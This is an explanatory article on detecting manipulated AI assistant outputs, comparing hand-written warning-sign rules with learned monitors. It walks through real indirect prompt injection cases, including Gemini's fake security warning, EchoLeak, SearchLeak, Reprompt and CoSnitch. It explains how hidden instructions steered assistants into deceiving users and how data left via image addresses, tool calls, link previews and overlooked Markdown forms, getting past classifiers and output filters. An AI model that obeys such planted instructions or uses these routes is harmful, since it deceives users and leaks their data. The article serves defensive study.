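# Hand-Written Warning Signs and Learned Monitors for Detecting Manipulated AI Outputs

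## Manipulated outputs and the two ways of checking for them

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, now read emails, web pages and documents for their users and report what they find. Strangers write much of this material, and they can write it so that the model's report misleads the user. A manipulated output is an answer whose content a third party has steered against the interest of the user who sees it, such as a false security warning, a scammer's phone number or a link that leaks private data. Companies that run assistants can look for such answers with two kinds of detector: a list of warning signs written by a person, such as urgent wording or a web address, and a model that judges whether a text looks manipulated. The model either has learned to do this from examples or follows a written instruction.

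### The Gemini case of July 2025

On 10 July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, published a flaw that an outside researcher had found in Gemini for Google Workspace, Google's suite of office tools. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains how the attack worked. An attacker writes a harmless-looking email and adds an instruction to Gemini, formatted to appear on screen as blank space. The email has no links or attachments for a spam filter to catch. When the recipient asks Gemini for a summary, Gemini processes the email's underlying code, which includes the hidden instruction along with the visible text. It follows the instruction and ends its summary with a security warning and a phone number to call. The recipient, who never saw the instruction, believes the warning comes from Google. If they call the number, they reach the attacker, who can then persuade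 them to reveal a password.

The technique is an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads for its user. Figueroa attributed its success partly to safeguards that focused on text the user could see, and partly to the instruction's tone, which made it sound like an order from an administrator. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker can send such emails in bulk, but each victim still has to act on the warning. The technology news site TechSpot pointed out that Gmail's mobile app already produced summaries without being asked.

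Several of Figueroa's remedies deal with the email itself, such as stripping out invisible text before the model reads it. Another scans the finished summary for phone numbers, web addresses or urgent security language, and flags or suppresses the summary if it finds any. That filter would have caught the false warning in the demonstration, which had both a phone number and an urgent tone. It would also flag or suppress a faithful summary of a dentist's request to call a number about an appointment. Figueroa gave no figures for how often the filter would catch manipulated summaries or flag faithful ones.

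In IT Brew's *In summary*, Google spokesperson Ross Richendrfer called defence against prompt injection a "continued priority" and pointed to exercises in which Google attacks its own models to train them. Richendrfer added that Google had not yet seen active attacks of this kind. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had also updated its models to recognise such prompts and block phishing links. The technique still worked on 15 July, the day of that report, and Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive showed IT Brew screenshots of a successful trial. In Breen's version, however, Gemini began its answer by mentioning that the email held a hidden warning, which might have alerted an attentive reader.

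The statement about real-world use is now out of date, at least for email in general. By the end of that July, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the security company Barracuda, had reported attacks with malicious prompts inside benign-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covered a phishing campaign that Barracuda found later. Its emails carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant, which could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

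Nobody seems to have a good count of such attacks. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year in a row. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, notes that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because security teams work so hard to block the attack. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it. When Google scanned an archive of the public web, it found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, most of them crude.

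### What counts as manipulated

The definition requires both a third party and harm to the user. Google's scan found website authors who had planted instructions asking AI summaries to add useful context, which Google counted as benign. It also found businesses that had planted text to make assistants promote them over their competitors. This harms a user who wanted an honest comparison, even if the recommended firm is real.

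An answer can be dangerously wrong with no third party involved. For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked a model where to log in to the services of 50 brands. Of the 131 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the site) in its answers, 34 per cent did not belong to the brand. Most of these were unregistered, parked or inactive, so a criminal could take them over; the rest belonged to unrelated businesses. The questions were plain, with no adversarial input, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs*. OWASP lists misinformation as a separate risk from prompt injection. Either could harm the user just as badly, and a scanner that looks for web addresses would flag both, but the remedies differ. Giving a model better information helps correct its mistakes but does not stop an outsider from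 planting text.

Other outputs are harmful because the user asked for harm. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and talks the model out of its restrictions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, which come through the user's own conversation with the model, from indirect prompt injections, which come through outside data that the model picks up. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), adds that the user is the victim in many indirect attacks. The difference matters for detection because a filter built to stop dangerous topics is not designed to catch a polite sentence containing a phone number.

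Ordinary phishing, in which one person writes a deceptive email to another, needs no model. The email arrives under a sender's name, so a mail filter can weigh the sender's address and reputation along with the wording, whereas a manipulated output arrives under the assistant's name. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, warned that users with no experience of such attacks might trust a search engine's answer more than a phishing email. One message can both deceive a person and manipulate an assistant, as in the campaign that Barracuda analysed.

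All these distinctions depend on where an answer's content came from. A detector that examines only the answer has to infer this from the wording.

### Indirect prompt injection and where a check can sit

Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email through the same channel, with no firm boundary between the instructions and the text to be processed. An attacker therefore needs only a way to get text into the model's input, not access to the model itself or the user's account.

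Email delivers planted text directly, but a web page has to turn up in a search first. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticizes earlier demonstrations for showing what a model does with planted text without showing whether natural questions would lead the model to it. Once the text reaches the model, the effects include fraudulent recommendations, false summaries, and data theft. The EchoLeak attack, for example, used a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

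A guardrail is any separate check that blocks or flags text, either before a language model reads it or before the user sees the model's answer. Another check can hold an action, such as a payment or a deletion, until someone approves it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives an example of each: a classifier for emails and files, the removal of suspicious links from answers, and a request for confirmation before Gemini deletes calendar events.

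Of these places, the email held the strongest clue in the Gemini case, since few honest senders have reason to address invisible instructions to an assistant. The summary no longer contained that clue, and the warning appeared as plain text like the rest. Checking Gemini's actions would not have helped because Gemini took none, and the user would have made the phone call.

There is still a good argument for checking the answer. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the ways to plant a malicious instruction are "infinite", so a defence that recognises one of them will miss the next. A scam that depends on a phone call has fewer ways to vary the answer, which must somehow give the victim a number. But this advantage applies only to attacks that need something recognisable in the answer. One of the Barracuda examples that Mascellino relays is a résumé with a hidden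 instruction for a screening tool to give the candidate full marks. The tool's answer would contain a high score and quite possibly nothing else unusual.

### Red-flag rules and learned monitors

A red-flag rule is a hand-written test that flags any text containing a specified feature. Figueroa's filter amounts to three such rules joined by "or". A programmer can express the rule for phone numbers as a pattern of digits and the rule for urgency as a list of phrases. Each rule detects whether its feature is present, but not why. Anyone can see which feature triggered the rule, and changing the rule may take a single line of code. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says the advantage of fixed rules is speed, because engineers can write a pattern match for a new attack sooner than they can retrain a model.

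A learned monitor is a model that scores a text as manipulated or not. Engineers can train one on labelled examples or prompt a general language model to act as judge. Its score can depend on the whole context, so the same phone number might pass in a plumber's message but be flagged in an unexplained security notice. The reasons for a score are harder to inspect than a hand-written rule, and the monitor needs more upkeep. According to Gavish, engineers at Google generate variants of each newly discovered attack, retrain the classifiers on some of them and keep others for testing; for the prompted models, they revise the instructions. NIST cautions that such detectors can themselves be attacked, and that they may fail in the same cases as the model they are supposed to check.

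### Counting the errors

Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 answers, of which 50 are manipulated. The figures are invented, to show how the measures work.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary answers | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All answers | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of manipulated texts that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are manipulated, here 40 out of 59, or about 68 per cent. Nearly a third of the flagged texts are therefore ordinary, even though the false-positive rate is only 2 per cent. Precision falls as the base rate (the share of all texts that are manipulated) falls, even if the detector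 stays the same.

A learned monitor gives each answer a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If the operator sets a higher threshold, the monitor might flag only 30 of the manipulated answers and 5 of the ordinary ones. The detection rate then drops to 60 per cent and the false-positive rate to about 0.5 per cent, while precision rises to about 86 per cent. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. A single red-flag rule has no threshold, so its author can adjust it only by rewriting it or requiring two features together.

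### What a comparison has to settle

The choice between the two detectors depends first on what each can catch. False warnings and scam numbers appear in the text of an answer, so a detector can look for them. Greshake and colleagues also describe answers that hide particular sources or facts from the user. A list of features cannot match a missing sentence, and a learned monitor could detect the omission only if it had the source material to compare with the answer.

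Searching for warning signs can also produce false alarms. Google began its web scan by searching for phrases typical of prompt injections, and most of what came back was harmless: research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, which can share their wording with an attack. Google then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page around it, and people reviewed the results. The scan covered web pages, not model answers, and Google published no error rates for either stage, so we can't tell from it how much Gemini improved on the phrase search. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. According to Google's help page, Gemini in Workspace may show a warning, leave out part of the material or give no answer. In the last case, a user with an innocent email gets no summary.

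An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector. The attacker can learn from a published rule what to avoid, and may discover through repeated attempts what a monitor lets through. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues that a filter which catches 99 per cent of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because the attacker looks for the remaining 1 per cent and needs to succeed only once. This argument is hard to dispute when one successful attack can expose all the secrets in a mailbox. It is less decisive for fake warnings sent in bulk, where stopping 99 per cent would protect many people, unless the attacker finds the version that gets through and sends it to everyone.

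## Links and contact details as warning signs

Figueroa's proposal to scan Gemini's summaries for phone numbers and web addresses rests on an idea about what an attacker needs. A thief who wants a password or a private document must have some way to receive it. Written out, the argument for such rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker wants something from the victim.
2. Getting it requires a channel, such as a link, a phone number, an email address or an image that loads from the attacker's server.
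3. The channel must appear in the model's output.
4. A detector that finds every channel in the output will therefore find every attack that can succeed.

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes a flaw that the security firm reported to Microsoft in January 2026. Text planted in an email could make Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, end its summary with a fake security alert and a link. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and put their content into the link. The attacker would have received that content only if someone clicked. Microsoft traced the problem partly to the way some email programs displayed summaries and handled links, and it finished rolling out a fix on 11 March.

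### Attacks that need no channel

An attacker may only want to influence a decision, which the victim can make without contacting them. Security researchers at Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that 31 legitimate companies had used to try to promote themselves. The companies typically put the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the user's assistant and told it to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, a later answer can recommend the company by name without including a link, and the customer can look up its website. Microsoft counted only attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time, so nobody knows how many recommendations they changed.

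The link that the user clicked is a better clue than the company's name, because a rule that treated the name as a channel would have to flag every answer that names a company. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This is also a red-flag rule, but it applies to the assistant's input.

A false fact can do harm in the same way. In *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers at the data-security company Varonis planted a false entry in Copilot's memory, and Copilot then told the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. If the user leaves the vulnerability unrepaired, an attacker can exploit it without any reply from the user. Microsoft gives the example of a business that hides text on its website so that an AI screening tool skips an audit of it. A scan for links and numbers would not flag either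 answer.

### Channels outside the answer

Other attacks need a channel but can keep it out of the answer. In the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed, the malicious attachment was already in the email, so the assistant's summary only had to present the message as legitimate, which it could do without a link.

Data can also leave without passing through the answer. Microsoft (2025) lists four routes that researchers have demonstrated:

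- An image in the answer has an address that contains the stolen data. The user's browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.
- A link in the answer contains the data in the same way, but the user has to click it.
- The assistant sends the data itself with one of its tools, for example by writing to a public code repository.
- The assistant's behaviour gives the data away. If an attacker can observe whether the assistant calls a tool, each call or absence of a call can reveal one bit.

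A scanner that reads answers can see a web address only when the attack uses an image or a link. The ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches and reads on the user's behalf, used a tool instead. According to The Record, an email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and then open a web page that the attacker controlled. The researchers who found the flaw said a business customer would have had almost no way of detecting the theft.

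The operator of an assistant can close part of this gap by scanning its outgoing requests as well as its answers, because a request to the attacker's server has to include an address. The argument then holds for most data theft, but not for the one-bit signals or for attacks that aim only to change the reader's mind.

### Building the detector

The detector first extracts every candidate, meaning any string that could serve as a channel. For links, it has to read the underlying address as well as the displayed text because, as Permiso points out, a dangerous link can have safe-looking text. It then normalises the candidates so that the same number or address always takes the same form. It removes spaces and brackets from phone numbers and adds the country code. For web addresses, it puts the domain in lower case and extracts any second address nested inside the first. The detector can make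 mistakes even at this stage, because an order number may look just like a phone number.

Next comes the decision. Let C be the set of candidates in an answer, B a list of known bad links and numbers, V the links and numbers that a person can see in the source material, and L a list of verified contacts that the organisation keeps. Four rules can easily pass for the same thing, because someone might describe any of them as "filtering links":

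- Presence: raise an alarm if C contains anything at all.
- Reputation: raise an alarm if any member of C is also in B.
- Provenance: raise an alarm if any member of C is in neither V nor L. A stricter version ignores V and accepts only the contacts in L.
- Rendering ban: never load an external image, whatever its address. This rule raises no alarm and makes no judgement about the text.

In one invented example, a supplier's email about a delivery contains a hidden instruction, and the summary ends with a warning that the user's account is at risk and a fake support number to call. In another, a faithful summary of a bank's email about a blocked card includes the bank's real number, which appears in plain view in the email.

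| Rule | Fake support number | Bank's real number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Flags | Flags |
| Reputation | Passes until someone reports the number | Passes |
| Provenance, visible source or contact list | Flags | Passes |
| Provenance, contact list only | Flags | Passes if the bank is on the list |
| Rendering ban | No effect | No effect |

The presence rule catches the fraud but also raises a false alarm about the bank. The reputation rule avoids that false alarm, but it doesn't protect the fraud's first victims, and a fraudster can switch to a new number once the old one is on the list. The provenance rule distinguishes the two summaries, provided that V leaves out hidden text. The fake number came from the email's hidden instruction, so a programmer who compared the summary with the email's full code would find the number there and let it through.

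Provenance checks also have limits. If a fraudster poses as the bank and writes a fake number in plain view, the summary will repeat it faithfully, and comparing the summary with the visible email won't reveal the fraud. The stricter version, which relies on a list, would flag the number, but it would also flag the dentist, the plumber and anyone else missing from the list. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, there may be no visible source to compare with, which leaves only the list. A good list would still catch the wrong login addresses that Netcraft's researchers got by asking plain questions.

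### Provenance and rendering rules in use

OpenAI applies a form of provenance check to web addresses that ChatGPT is about to load by itself. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can load an address if the index contains that exact address. Otherwise, it tries a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The reasoning is that an address that is already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, whereas an attacker who wants to steal a password through an address needs a new one that contains the password. In what OpenAI calls rare cases, the user sees the information that would go to the third party and can refuse to send it.

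OpenAI considered a simpler list of trusted sites but found two faults with it. A trusted site may redirect the visitor to an untrusted one, and a strict list would cause so many false alarms that people would learn to click through the warnings. However, OpenAI acknowledges that checking a page against the public index does not establish that its content is trustworthy. A scam page that the crawler has already found would pass.

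The rendering ban is older. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, says that its author reported the leak through images to both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. That May, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading images in general. OpenAI's weaker fix came in December. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, was somewhat puzzled that ChatGPT checked whether each external image was safe instead of blocking them all.

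Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. A complete ban on external images is deterministic because it stops leaks through those images whatever an attacker gets the model to write, but it also blocks harmless images.

The guarantee covers only the program that enforces the ban. Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message, and PromptArmor, a security company, points out that fetching the preview sends the same request as clicking the link. An assistant that replies through one of these apps can leak data as soon as it answers, even without an image.

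### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three premises of the channel argument and still got past Microsoft's filters. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security start-up Aim Security, discovered the flaw in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical.

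The attack began with an email from an outsider to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with the company's internal files. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email.

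Microsoft used a learned monitor, a classifier that checked incoming text for prompt injections, but it missed the EchoLeak email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the Aim Labs disclosure, Ravia (2025) explains that the email's instructions read like a request to its human recipient. Ravia thinks this makes such an email inherently hard to detect, though not impossible, and adds that good examples of real attacks for training a classifier are scarce.

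An output filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with more than one way to write a link or an image. The filter recognised the usual way but missed a less common one. Willison (2025), commenting on the disclosure, credits Microsoft for the policy of showing only links to approved internal sites, but says the company forgot to apply the filter to the less common form.

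The last obstacle was the browser, which Copilot's web page restricted to loading images from a list of approved domains. One of those domains hosted a Microsoft service that would fetch any other address on request. The browser was therefore allowed to send a request to this service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

These two output controls failed at different stages. The link filter had a sound decision rule but never extracted the link it needed to check. Even the crude presence rule would have flagged the answer if it had parsed the notation the way the display program did. The browser did receive the image's address, but the list approved it based on its domain, regardless of where the request would end up. OpenAI has objected to lists of trusted sites for much the same reason. According to a Google statement quoted by the security firm Checkmarx, Gemini was not vulnerable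 to the image route because Google's software does not display external images.

The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security issues in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the repair took unusually long, partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft's teams had to learn about it first. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, dates the completed fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and links in the overlooked notation from outside material before the model reads it.

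Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Ravia knew of no affected customers. It is therefore evidence of what a determined researcher could get past the filters, but not of how often such filters fail in ordinary use. Accounts differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a working product, whereas Willison saw it as an extended version of an attack already found in a dozen products.

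### The Copilot leaks of 2026

A year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis disclosed a similar leak, *SearchLeak* (2026), in the search function of the business version of Copilot. The attack started differently, with the victim clicking once on a genuine Microsoft link that contained the attacker's instructions. The data then left in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak, and a service on Microsoft's list of approved domains (this time part of Bing) passed the request on to the attacker.

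This time the output guard failed because it neutralised the image only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the request. Tests on finished answers would have missed this problem. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of active exploitation.

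Varonis found two more leaks in the consumer version of Copilot, and neither needed a link or an image in the answer. Both began when a user clicked a link to Copilot, and in both Copilot sent the data out by opening a web page. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a safeguard that removed private information from Copilot's first web request but not from later ones. Microsoft had patched the leak by the time Underhill (2026) reported it on 14 January 2026 in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. The leak did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

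In CoSnitch, the attack that also planted the false memory, Copilot could read a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside server. To a network monitor, the request looked like an ordinary one to open a page for a summary. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, an even longer wait than for EchoLeak. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited it.

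In Reprompt, as in EchoLeak, a safeguard covered one case and missed the next. As with ShadowLeak, though, even the most careful search of the displayed answer would not have found the channel in Reprompt or CoSnitch. A check like OpenAI's on outgoing addresses would have been more likely to catch them, because an address containing freshly stolen data should not be in any public index. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a fourth leak, which Microsoft has also patched, that used Copilot's preview of web content. The preview is another place where a program can contact an outside server, and anyone who relies on channel rules has to find all such places before an attacker does.

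## Urgent and persuasive language as a warning sign

The filter that Figueroa proposed for Gemini also looks for urgent security language. A phone scammer has to include a phone number, but can soften the urgent wording or use another kind of persuasion to get the victim to call before checking the story.

### How an urgency rule works

The simplest urgency rule raises an alarm if a text contains any phrase from a list. The listed phrases set a deadline ("within 24 hours"), demand speed ("act now") or threaten a loss, such as a closed account. A program can also count the matches, or divide the count by the length of the text so that long messages don't score higher just for being long. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026) calculated all three measures in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*. They compiled their lists by reading known phishing and legitimate emails, and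 their urgency list includes "immediately" and "expires today".

A list of urgent phrases matches words rather than meaning. It flags "there is no need to act immediately" but misses "the office closes at noon", which could be more urgent. Urgent requests can also vary more than links. A link can take an unexpected form, as EchoLeak showed, but it still has to work when a program loads it or a person clicks it, while an urgent request only has to make sense to a reader.

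Suppose that an assistant summarises three emails, all invented:

- A bank has blocked a customer's card after a suspicious payment. The customer must confirm the payment today or the card will stay blocked.
- An employer reminds staff that enrolment for health insurance closes on Friday. Anyone who misses the deadline loses cover for the year.
- A supplier's newsletter contains a hidden instruction. The summary ends by thanking the user for renewing a subscription, and gives the price and a number to call with any questions.

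The rule flags the bank's alert and the employer's reminder, which are both genuine, and passes the scam, which a provenance check would catch.

The false alarm about the bank could do harm, since the customer needs that message quickly. Some people already distrust such alerts. *Falling for Phishing* (2021), a study of how people respond to email, found that they sometimes refused to click links in urgent messages about their bank accounts even when they felt the email was legitimate. A warning from the assistant would give them another reason to ignore the bank.

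The calm scam resembles a common kind of phishing. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Sixteen per cent were about invoices, and 59 per cent of those directed the recipient to a phone number or a messaging service, often to cancel a charge. In an older collection they used for comparison, that share rose from 7 per cent in 2015 to 47 per cent in 2025. The researchers classified emails by theme and requested action, not by tone, so many of these invoices may also have been urgent. But an unexpected charge gives people a reason to call even if the email never tells them to hurry.

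### Urgent words in phishing and ordinary email

Hamid and colleagues tested their lists on 82,078 emails, slightly more than half of them malicious. The table gives the average share of an email's words that came from each list. When an email's score on one list rises by one standard deviation and its other scores stay the same, the odds that it is malicious are multiplied by the odds ratio.

| Word list | Malicious emails | Legitimate emails | Odds ratio |
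| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.28% | 0.05% | 2.02 |
| Greed | 0.35% | 0.09% | 1.59 |
| Urgency | 0.38% | 0.22% | 1.26 |
| Authority | 0.31% | 0.40% | 0.92 |
| Fear | 0.11% | 0.35% | 0.61 |
| Neutral, formal wording | 0.26% | 0.97% | 0.38 |

Urgent words were more common in malicious emails, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. In a random pair of one malicious and one legitimate email, the malicious one will have the higher urgency score only 2.7 percentage points more often than the legitimate one. Hamid and colleagues attribute the overlap to legitimate emails that also sound urgent, such as deadline reminders. Fear words were more common in legitimate email, perhaps because the list included everyday office words such as "problem" and "error".

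The malicious emails were largely spam and advance-fee fraud, which rely more on promised rewards than on threats. Urgency might therefore separate false security warnings from ordinary mail better than it separated these emails.

Eleven word lists combined caught 86 per cent of the malicious emails in a test sample but also flagged 46 per cent of the legitimate ones. A classifier that used all the words in an email was right 98.5 per cent of the time. Some of that advantage may come from quirks of the sources, because the training and test emails came from the same six. When the researchers held out one source that contained only phishing, the combined lists missed 71 per cent of its emails. They reported no such test for the all-words classifier.

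Urgency looks far more useful in a set of 146 workplace emails described by Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. Urgent language appears in 62 per cent of the phishing emails and 10 per cent of the legitimate ones, which would be the detection and false-positive rates of a rule that recognised it perfectly. But the researchers created the emails with ChatGPT and controlled which cues went into them, so the figures reflect their design and not how often urgency appears in real mail.

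### Ten detectors and machine-written phishing

Most of the emails that Hamid and colleagues used predate language models, which can now write both scams and routine notices. In the survey *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested how this affects detection. They ran ten phishing detectors as released, five from academic research and five from industry. The ten included filters built around hand-written rules, such as SpamAssassin, and learned models, such as SecureNet.

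They compared the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes. TP is the number of phishing messages that a detector flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of ordinary messages it flags and TN the number it passes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The invented detector from the first section would score about 0.72.

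Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written text than on human-written text. SecureNet, the best of them on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor. But the human-written and machine-written messages came from different public datasets, so other differences between the datasets may explain part of the drop.

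To find out what had changed, Chen and colleagues used a trained model to score each message for six principles of persuasion: authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof, scarcity and commitment. Urgency usually belongs under scarcity, since a deadline makes time scarce. The researchers then looked at the 21 possible pairs of principles, such as authority with scarcity, including each principle paired with itself.

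In human-written text, every pair scored higher in phishing than in ordinary mail, with effect sizes from 0.11 to 0.30. On the same kind of scale, the effect for Hamid's urgency list was 0.027 (2.7 points). In machine-written text, only two pairs scored higher in phishing, with effects below 0.04. Twelve scored slightly lower in phishing, and seven showed no significant difference.

This happened because machine-written phishing scored higher than human-written phishing, but for most pairs the scores of ordinary mail rose even more. The score for liking paired with itself, for example, rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in ordinary mail. Language models seem to write warm, persuasive prose in both phishing and ordinary mail.

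This finding weakens the case for scanning an assistant's answers for persuasive language, because the ordinary answers are machine-written too. The comparison is indirect, though, because Chen and colleagues tested complete phishing messages, whereas a hidden instruction may add only a sentence or two to an otherwise faithful summary. An urgent warning might stand out more in a flat summary than in a persuasive email, or the assistant might rephrase it in the same even tone as the rest. The benchmark can't show which is more common.

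### What the missed messages had in common

Chen and colleagues took machine-written phishing messages that SecureNet had caught and compared those that PhishingV3, the best of the industrial detectors, also caught with those it missed. They made this comparison separately for each of five language models. Urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed messages, depending on the model. Requests to log in or deal with an account were 17 to 34 points less common, and requests to submit information were 17 to 28 points less common. A conversational style was not significantly more or less common.

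PhishingV3 may therefore depend on explicit demands and miss messages that lack them. But these are correlations, and the messages without urgent wording may have differed in other ways that made them harder to catch. The comparison also leaves out everything SecureNet missed.

A more controlled experiment used a language model to rewrite the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. One method mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rules, and the third allowed fairly free rewriting. The detectors' results differed significantly between the three versions. Since the original messages were the same, the rewriting must have caused the difference.

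Free rewriting changed the persuasion in the messages most. Among the freely rewritten messages, explicit urgency was about 15 percentage points less common in those the detectors missed than in those they caught, and requests about logins and accounts were 36 to 38 points less common. Yet the messages that SecureNet missed scored higher for persuasion based on scarcity. A message can evidently put pressure on a reader without using the words usually associated with pressure, and a list of phrases would miss such a message. The experiment shows that rewriting affects detection, but the link with particular cues is again only a correlation.

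Detection also depended on which language model wrote the phishing, so a detector that does well on one model's messages may do poorly on another's. When the researchers kept the prompts and procedure the same but switched the model to DeepSeek, SecureNet caught 7 per cent of the messages, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 88 per cent. These rates don't account for false alarms, so XGBoost is not necessarily the better detector.

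Attackers who can avoid urgent language may still use it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that machine-written malicious emails did not differ significantly from human-written ones in their sense of urgency. Attackers may have kept the urgency because it still worked, or because filters weren't stopping their emails.

### How readers react to urgency

Attackers should be less willing to give up urgent language the more it helps them. They lose little by dropping it if it makes readers suspicious as often as it convinces them. But if urgency usually works, a rule that forces attackers into calmer wording will protect some readers even when the calmer messages get past it.

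The evidence on readers is mixed. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate phishing emails that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written about their own workplaces. The participants then explained why the most convincing emails worked and the least convincing ones failed. They mentioned urgency 82 times, 43 times as a reason to believe an email and 39 times as a reason to doubt it. One said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking". Another noticed the pressure, became wary and asked, "Why must this be urgent?"

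Participants mentioned personal relevance about four times as often as urgency, and two-thirds of their comments about relevance were favourable. When GPT-4o had only the person's workplace to work with, participants said they would open the link in 32 per cent of cases. When it also had their name, job, a colleague and a shared project, the figure was 43 per cent. A scammer can therefore persuade people without urgent language, at least with enough information about them.

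Urgency may still affect real victims despite the near-even split. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, which probably made them more suspicious of pressure than they would be on a busy morning. They also saw no legitimate emails for comparison, and Francia and colleagues did not control which messages were urgent. By contrast, *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) reports a survey in which average susceptibility was 0.70 for emails with urgency cues and 0.53 for those without, the largest effect of all the email characteristics surveyed.

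### Urgency as one feature among several

Urgency alone is too weak a reason to block an answer. A rule that blocked urgent language would suppress many of the messages users most need to see promptly, and an attacker could avoid it by changing a few words. Urgency could still help a detector that also considers links, senders and the rest of the text.

Winokur and colleagues tested this kind of combination on their 146 emails. They labelled six cues in each email: urgent language, a link, an attachment, a generic greeting, an external sender and a request for personal information. A simple classifier was right 77 per cent of the time with the cues alone, 75 per cent with the text alone and 83 per cent with both. A more flexible classifier reached 96 per cent with the text alone, and the cues added less than one point. The cues helped most when the classifier made poor use of the text. However,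 the set is small, and the researchers did not test urgency separately from the other five cues.

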